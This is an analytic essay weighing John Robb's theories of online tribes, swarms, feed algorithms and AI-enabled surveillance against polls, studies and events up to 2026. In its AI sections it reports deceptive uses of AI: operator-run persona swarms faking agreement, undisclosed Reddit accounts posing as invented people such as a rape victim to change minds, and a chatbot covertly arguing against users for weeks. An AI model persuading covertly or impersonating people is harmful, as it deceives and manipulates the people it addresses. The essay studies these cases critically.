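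The red network, the coalition for Trump, found a different way to last. In *The Pursuit of Chaos*, Robb (2025) contrasts the millions of semi-anonymous users of 2016 with the few hundred large, professional accounts that he says ran the network in 2024. On each account, one person interprets events as they happen and revises that interpretation as followers push back. Followers stay for the person, so the network no longer depends on a single goal. On The Jim Rutt Show, Robb said that Musk's endorsement that summer removed the stigma of supporting Trump, that podcasters such as Joe Rogan followed, and that these accounts won the election while the official campaign contributed almost nothing. Some of the account owners then took government jobs. Musk led the cost-cutting effort known as DOGE, and Tulsi Gabbard became director of national intelligence.

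The appointments are the best evidence for this account, since few earlier administrations had drawn so heavily on people with large online followings. The claim about the election is much weaker, because other factors may explain the result. Musk also spent more than $250 million on the race, some of it on door-to-door canvassers. Voters were angry about inflation, and governing parties lost ground in nearly every wealthy democracy that voted that year.

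It is also doubtful that the red network solved the problem of persistence. Musk left the government in May 2025 and was feuding with Trump within days. That June, in "The Hard Fork", Robb wrote that the network had almost collapsed over war with Iran. By December he was describing Trump as its plausible promise and predicting that it would be heavily defeated in 2028 without him. A network that depends on one man being on the ballot has much the same difficulty persisting as a swarm.

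### The reaction to the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. *The Perma-War* (Robb, 2022) claims that a networked swarm, not the US government, launched the new "cold war" that followed. On The Jim Rutt Show, Robb described companies cutting their ties with Russia all at once and online groups expelling Russian members. He thinks hostility to Putin was so intense because people blamed Putin for Trump's election. He also thinks that the swarm turned a regional war into a global one, drove Russia toward China and dismissed the risk of nuclear war, and that nobody could stop it.

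Rutt objected that this looked more like the work of elites, the traditional internationalists in both parties. Robb conceded that officials started the reaction but said the swarm's response was much bigger.

Rutt has the better case on state sanctions. American and European officials had been preparing them for months. Within days of the invasion, governments had frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and agreed to cut several large banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. No crowd can do either. Public anger may have helped overcome German and Italian reluctance over SWIFT, but it was hardly confined to Trump's opponents. In a Pew survey that March, 85% of Americans favored strict sanctions, including large majorities of both parties.

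Robb's account works better for companies. On March 8, after days of calls for a boycott, McDonald's announced that it was closing its Russian restaurants, and a team at Yale eventually listed more than 1,000 companies that had promised to cut back further than the law required. But Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani found that of 1,404 EU and G7 companies with subsidiaries in Russia, fewer than 9% had sold or closed at least one by late November 2022. The Yale team disputed their data, and selling a business in wartime is slow. Still, the gap between the two counts is about what one would expect from a swarm, because it can pressure a company into an announcement within a week but has usually dispersed before anyone checks whether the company left.

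The danger was smaller than Robb suggests. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early March 2022, about three quarters of Americans supported a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which could have meant shooting down Russian aircraft, but President Biden refused to impose one. Russia and China had also declared a partnership with "no limits" three weeks before the invasion.

Robb had been studying swarms for almost twenty years, but he did not predict this one, which he later considered among the most dangerous. In The Jim Rutt Show's *John Robb on War in Ukraine*, from the first days of the war, he agreed that Russia would probably win decisively in under two weeks. He expected sanctions to erode as countries sought exemptions and European defense spending to rise very little, and he doubted that people who lived mostly online would fight. Many experts also expected a quick Russian victory, and he was right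 that China and India would stay out of the sanctions.

### Minneapolis in 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, the federal government sent about 3,000 immigration agents to the Minneapolis area. An Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car on January 7, and Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, on January 24. Bystanders filmed both shootings.

On February 1, Robb wrote in "Igniting Minneapolis" that activists had tried and failed to repeat the success of the George Floyd protests. He describes them as a vanguard, a term from guerrilla theory for a small, dedicated group that provokes the government into discrediting itself. He says they trained volunteers to confront agents, wrote a manual, and built a database of sightings that alerted nearby members. He links to two posts on X for the training and the manual. After the killings, the activists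 had videos, widespread outrage and the support of two former presidents, but no national protest on the scale of 2020 followed.

*Networks Versus Hierarchies in Minneapolis’ Struggle Against ICE*, an essay from the Center for a Stateless Society, an anarchist think tank, interprets the same events in nearly the opposite way. The author concedes that committed radicals may have started the resistance but argues that it soon spread far beyond them. Residents followed agents' cars, blew whistles and filmed arrests because they had seen neighbors do it, and all they needed was a phone, a whistle or a car. They used closed groups on the encrypted messaging app Signal, so an infiltrator could expose only a small part of the network. This account is much closer to Robb's own model of an open-source network than the vanguard he describes is. The author sympathized with the residents, wrote from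 a distance while the conflict was going on, and gives no figures for the claim that they prevented many arrests.

The protesters soon got much of what they wanted locally. Tens of thousands had already marched through Minneapolis in bitter cold on January 23, while hundreds of businesses closed for the day. After Pretti's death, the administration sent Tom Homan, the White House border czar, to take charge. He withdrew 700 agents on February 4 and announced the end of the operation on February 12. He was also under pressure from Senate Democrats, who were refusing to fund the Department of Homeland Security without new limits on its agents. The government said it had made more than 4,000 arrests by then, so it could claim to have finished the job.

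National protests also grew. On March 28, the organizers of the "No Kings" demonstrations against Trump held their main rally in neighboring St. Paul and claimed about eight million participants at more than 3,000 events. Organizers tend to overcount, but the New York Times estimated that the largest single day of the 2020 protests drew only about half a million people. The 2020 protests were much more like a swarm, though, because they started without a schedule and continued for weeks, whereas established groups planned No Kings well in advance as a protest against Trump's whole presidency. Robb was right that nothing like the 2020 protests had started by February 1, but if he meant that the activists had therefore failed, he was wrong.

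Robb's theory would be more useful if it could predict which videos will set off a swarm. The footage of Pretti had everything he says made the Floyd video work: a sympathetic victim, an obvious enemy and a pattern that millions already believed in. So did the footage of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer choked to death in 2014, but far fewer people protested than after Floyd's death. Robb's list of what went well in 2020, from passive police to corporate donations, may explain the difference. In 2026 the federal government was the protesters' target and most large companies kept quiet. Those conditions are visible beforehand, so someone could use them to forecast swarms. But then the behavior of institutions would explain much of what Robb attributes to empathy.

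### Was the blue network shattered?

In April 2025 Robb called the blue network "shattered and out of power". The next day, protesters gathered in more than 1,200 places nationwide under the slogan "Hands Off!". Groups such as Indivisible had spent weeks preparing. Indivisible began as an online guide to lobbying Congress and grew into a national organization with local chapters. Robb may have been right that online shaming had lost its force, but Trump's opponents could also stay together through organizations like this one.

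Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, published that month by the law firm WilmerHale. Robb had written in late April 2025 that the blue network might soon revive, and in December 2025 he predicted a harsh midterm for Republicans because the red network was splitting. His midterm forecast was correct but easy to make, since the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War. The result doesn't show that the blue network recovered, or that networks had much effect on the outcome. Robb's description of the blue network as "shattered" is still odd, because if a shared enemy holds a tribe together, the network should have been hardest to break when Trump was back in the White House.

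## What Robb says algorithms and AI do to tribes

Robb's tribes could form even on a network that showed every post in chronological order, but he also blames the software that chooses what people see. He says ranking systems meant to keep people on a site end up making them angry. He also says the AI that matters most sits between people online, so politics becomes a fight over who builds it. Finally, he fears that AI will let a company or government watch and correct everyone at once, leading to what he calls the long night. The claim about anger has the best evidence, but even that evidence supports a milder claim than Robb's.

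### Feeds and anger

In 2020 Robb told Voices of VR that the biggest AI systems he had seen were inside social networks. He compared them to the machine that wrecks the world to make paperclips in a well-known thought experiment. A company sets its software the goal of keeping people on the site, and the software does this by outraging them.

Facebook did some of this manually. In 2021 the Washington Post reported from leaked documents that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts in 2017. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and violence and were just as active, which suggests that Facebook could hold people's attention without the extra anger.

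For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked about 800 Twitter users in early 2023 to rate posts that the ranking algorithm had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The ranking therefore favored outrage, but most of the anger was present without it. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political picks.

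It is harder to show that such posts change anyone. During the 2020 election campaign, Meta let outside academics run experiments on users who agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy material on both platforms. Their polarization and political knowledge did not detectably change. In a companion experiment with another 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also detected no change in polarization.

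Robb told OODA Loop in 2021 that Facebook had muted political attacks before the 2020 election, that this had probably hurt Trump, and that outsiders could not measure the effect because they had no data. If he is right about the muting, these experiments are also limited, because they compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm. They began just after Facebook stopped rewarding posts for angry-face reactions.

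The 2025 experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues did find a small shift in feelings about the other party, perhaps because it changed only the placement of hostile posts. A language model rated each post for partisan hostility, and a browser extension moved the hostile ones up or down the feed without X's help. Facebook's chronological feeds also removed some hostility, but they added political content, and the two changes may have canceled each other out.

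*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier and colleagues, suggests another reason switching off an algorithm does so little. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions on the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party, though, and Robb's claim is more about hostility than policy.

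Tribes may not need a ranking algorithm. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulated platform with 500 AI users, with personas drawn from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and no algorithm personalized their feeds. They still sorted themselves into partisan clusters, a few accounts got most of the attention, and posts from extreme users spread further than those from moderates. A strictly chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme posts. The language model behind the users was trained on text from real platforms, so it may have produced caricatures of partisans. If real people behave similarly, Robb's older explanation, that people copy and pass on whatever works, explains tribes better than his paperclip comparison.

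### Who builds the software between people

In *Making Big Data Work for Us*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Robb (2021) describes AI systems as symbionts that live in the space between people, feeding on their data and giving them services in return. He never expected the important AI to resemble a human mind. In *The Dark Side of the Global Village*, a City Journal interview from the same year, he said that control of these systems was the prize in a global information war, and that the winner could use them to widen people's opportunities or to confine everyone to one orthodoxy.

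The X experiment supports Robb here, because a ranking system that one company controls changed what people thought about a presidential candidate. It does not show that Musk wanted this result, since an algorithm that rewards replies and reposts will favor whichever side attracts more of them.

People are fighting over the software. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. That July, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Robb expects the blue network to force AI into line, but these two early attempts came from Musk's company and Trump's government.

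In April 2025 Robb suggested that the blue network might revive if ChatGPT launched a social network. The Verge had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI was working on one. The closest thing OpenAI released that year was Sora, an app for sharing short AI-made videos, and it played no obvious part in the Democrats' recovery.

Robb also forecast that spring that AI-generated content would soon dominate packetized media. This forecast matters more for his theory, because it means an empathy trigger no longer needs a real victim. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, spread among critics of the government's response. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who had shared it, wrote that she didn't know where it came from and that it didn't matter, because it stood for what people were going through. Robb says he gets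 almost the same answer when he points out a hoax.

### Fake crowds and hidden persuasion

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas. Each would have a memory and a consistent identity, adapt to the replies it got, and seem to agree with the others independently. They call this a swarm, but unlike Robb's swarms, it has someone in charge. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so fake agreement might lead real people to join in. The article is a forecast and does not measure whether this works.

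University of Zurich researchers ran the nearest thing to a field test on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Over several months, their undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as invented people such as a rape victim. According to a draft of the results, the accounts changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did. Reddit users were furious when the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish. Persuasion is easier on this forum than in most places because people go there prepared to change their minds.

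Robb worries more about subtle influence. He told Voices of VR that AI could tone down or sway every conversation, and that the people who controlled the networks could decide elections with small pushes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested part of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

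This is evidence against the idea that AI can steer people without their noticing, at least through a chatbot. One point could still decide a close election if an opinion about one policy carried over into a vote, which is doubtful. The experiment also leaves out the tribe, because a chatbot argues with one person at a time. The software Robb worries about also controls which friends and enemies people hear from, and he would expect that to matter more.

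### The long night

Robb first feared censorship by companies. In 2020 he said that a platform's terms of service had become more important than the Constitution, and that the platform could control every American by changing them. After the platforms banned Trump in January 2021, he told City Journal that networked corporations were now the greatest danger to democracy. He expected no political backlash, because the bans were popular and politicians would be afraid of being next. But Florida and Texas passed laws against such bans that year, and in January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his ban.

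In *The Long Night Returns*, Robb (2025) says that a slide into the long night looked inexorable in 2020 and that Musk's purchase of Twitter only delayed it. He predicts that if Democrats win the presidency in 2028, regulators will pressure Tesla and SpaceX until Musk gives up X. The government and its allies could then run what he calls a surveillance state as a service. They would first use AI to censor every conversation and image on every platform. Next, they would train chatbots to refuse unorthodox conversations, which would affect the roughly one billion people he says use AI as a friend, tutor or adviser. Finally, an AI "minder" would profile each person, predict their behavior and punish infractions, for example by making them unemployable.

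Robb compares this with East Germany. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, needed about 91,000 employees and some 189,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Nobody had time to read most of what they collected, a limit that AI removes. On the podcast Trust Revolution, Robb argued that companies had already built all the parts of such a system in their ordinary business, so a government could switch it on simply by deciding to, or by mistake.

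The technology Robb fears mostly exists. Of the hate speech Facebook was removing by the end of 2020, its software found 97% before any user reported it. That figure leaves out hate speech Facebook didn't remove, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's own engineers thought the software was catching posts that accounted for only 3 to 5% of hate speech views. But today's language models handle context far better than those systems did, so poor accuracy is no longer much of a reason to dismiss Robb's fear.

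Governments have begun to use AI to monitor political speech. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive posts, including one complaining about police who shake down business owners. Older keyword filters would miss many such posts. The same month, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. This was again the Trump administration, so Robb's warning holds up better as a warning about whoever is in power than as a forecast about the blue network.

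Meta moved the other way. In January 2025 it said that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes, and it stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations. The long night requires the main platforms to enforce the same view, which they are not currently trying to do.

### Hollow states and the United Kingdom

In *Hollow State End Game*, from June 2026, Robb explains why a government would want such a system. He calls most of the world's countries hollow states, meaning they have discarded the nationalism that once gave citizens a common loyalty. Networked tribes based on race, religion or foreign causes take its place and compete until the government can no longer make coherent decisions. The government then loses legitimacy and resorts to tyranny, which networks and AI make easier. The UK is his example of this last stage.

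National feeling has weakened there. The British Social Attitudes survey found that the share of people proud of Britain's history fell from 86% in 2013 to 64% in 2023. Robb's other claims about the country need more correction:

| Robb's claim | What the records and reporting show |
|---|---|
| Police arrest 30 people a day under laws against offensive speech. | The Times counted 12,183 arrests in 2023, about 33 a day. The laws also cover threats, harassment and indecent messages, and courts sentenced only 1,119 people that year. |
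| "Non-assimilating" immigration has reached 19%. | That is a plausible figure for everyone born abroad, who made up 16.8% of people in England and Wales in the 2021 census. It says nothing about assimilation. Fewer than 2% of all residents spoke English badly or not at all. |
| Assaults by immigrants on citizens have soared. | No official series counts these. Violence in England and Wales has fallen a long way since the mid-1990s, while the foreign-born population has more than doubled. |
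| The EU fined X $140 million to force it to open its data. | The fine was €120 million, and researchers' access to data was one of three grounds. The others were misleading blue checkmarks and a poor archive of advertisements. |

The arrest figure is alarming even with these qualifications. In January 2025, Hertfordshire police sent six officers to arrest two parents who had complained about their daughter's school in emails and a WhatsApp group. The force later admitted that the arrests were unlawful and paid the parents £20,000.

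Robb also has a point about suppressed information. Louise Casey's official audit of group-based child sexual abuse found in June 2025 that police had failed to record the ethnicity of two thirds of perpetrators, and that officials had often avoided the subject. But the government published the audit and accepted its call for a national inquiry. Two months later, police leaders advised forces to consider releasing the ethnicity and nationality of suspects in high-profile cases, partly in response to the riots of 2024. Those riots had followed false rumors that a Muslim asylum seeker had murdered three girls in Southport. The lack of official information left room for the rumors, much as Robb would expect, but the authorities responded by releasing more information.

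It is hard to call this tyranny when Reform UK, a party that campaigns mainly against immigration, won more seats than any other party in England's local elections in May 2025. AI also plays a small part so far. Police in London scan faces in the street, over three million in a year, but they look for people on a watchlist, not for opinions. Robb wrote in December 2025 that Europe's version of the long night was crude, bureaucratic and low-tech.

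China is a deeper problem for the theory because Robb calls it an exception, a country that is not hollow, yet also uses it as his main example of surveillance and enforced conformity. If a strongly nationalist state built the most complete system of this kind, the loss of nationalism cannot be what drives governments to build one.

### Robb's remedies

Robb's main proposal is that people should own their data. At the 2021 hearing, he called the present arrangement "very feudal", with companies as the lords, according to IPWatchdog's *Senators Tear into Facebook and Google Reps During ‘Big Data, Big Questions’* (2021). In *Questions for the Record*, his later written answers to senators, he proposes that everyone in North Carolina, for example, would have a share in one pool of data. Brokers legally bound to act in their clients' interest would compete to represent residents, license the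 pool to companies that train AI, and pay out royalties. He prefers this to European privacy law, which in his view destroys data that an economy needs.

One person's data is worth little but reveals a lot about others. In *Response to Questions for the Record* (2021), another witness, Charlotte Slaiman of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, points out that data becomes more valuable as companies combine more of it from different sources. Acemoglu and colleagues show in *Too Much Data* (2022) that if a company can infer most of what it wants to know about someone from that person's friends, it can buy the rest very cheaply. Robb's pools would help people bargain, but they would also pay people to hand over the information that a surveillance state needs. Slaiman favored stronger regulation of the platforms instead.

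Robb also wants due process for people whom platforms punish. In his testimony, he asks for rules on when a company may ban someone or secretly hide their posts, prompt notice when it does, and a quick way to settle disputes. Reviewing bans afterward is more practical than holding a full hearing before each one, which would be unworkable given that Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in the last three months of 2020. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires review afterward. Under the Act, platforms must give users reasons for bans and hidden demotions, handle their complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement. These requirements are close to what Robb asks for, although he treats the Act as a tool of the long night.

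To exercise these rights, people would need a digital identity, which Robb proposes they register with government ID, much as they would open a bank account. He says it would exist alongside anonymity. But a system that links accounts to real people would be very useful to a censor, and a later government could make registration compulsory.

His third remedy is to keep shared standards to a minimum. In the written answers, Robb says that politicians should aim for the "minimum viable rule set" for a prosperous society and should not use data rules to shape people's behavior. Most people would probably accept that in principle, but they would disagree about what belongs in the set, and by Robb's own account tribes cannot agree on what they are for. A ban on threats would be easy to agree on, but a rule about hateful speech or medical misinformation would start the same fight again.

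Robb seems to have lost some hope in these reforms. On Trust Revolution, he described data ownership as a missed opportunity and doubted that encryption or Bitcoin could stop the long night. He now advises people to build AI agents they control. In a February 2026 post, he gives the example of the man who repairs Robb's pellet stove and has an agent that searches annotated manuals, diagnoses faults and finds parts. Such an agent may protect the man's income, but it gives him no say in what the platforms show him or whether they ban him.
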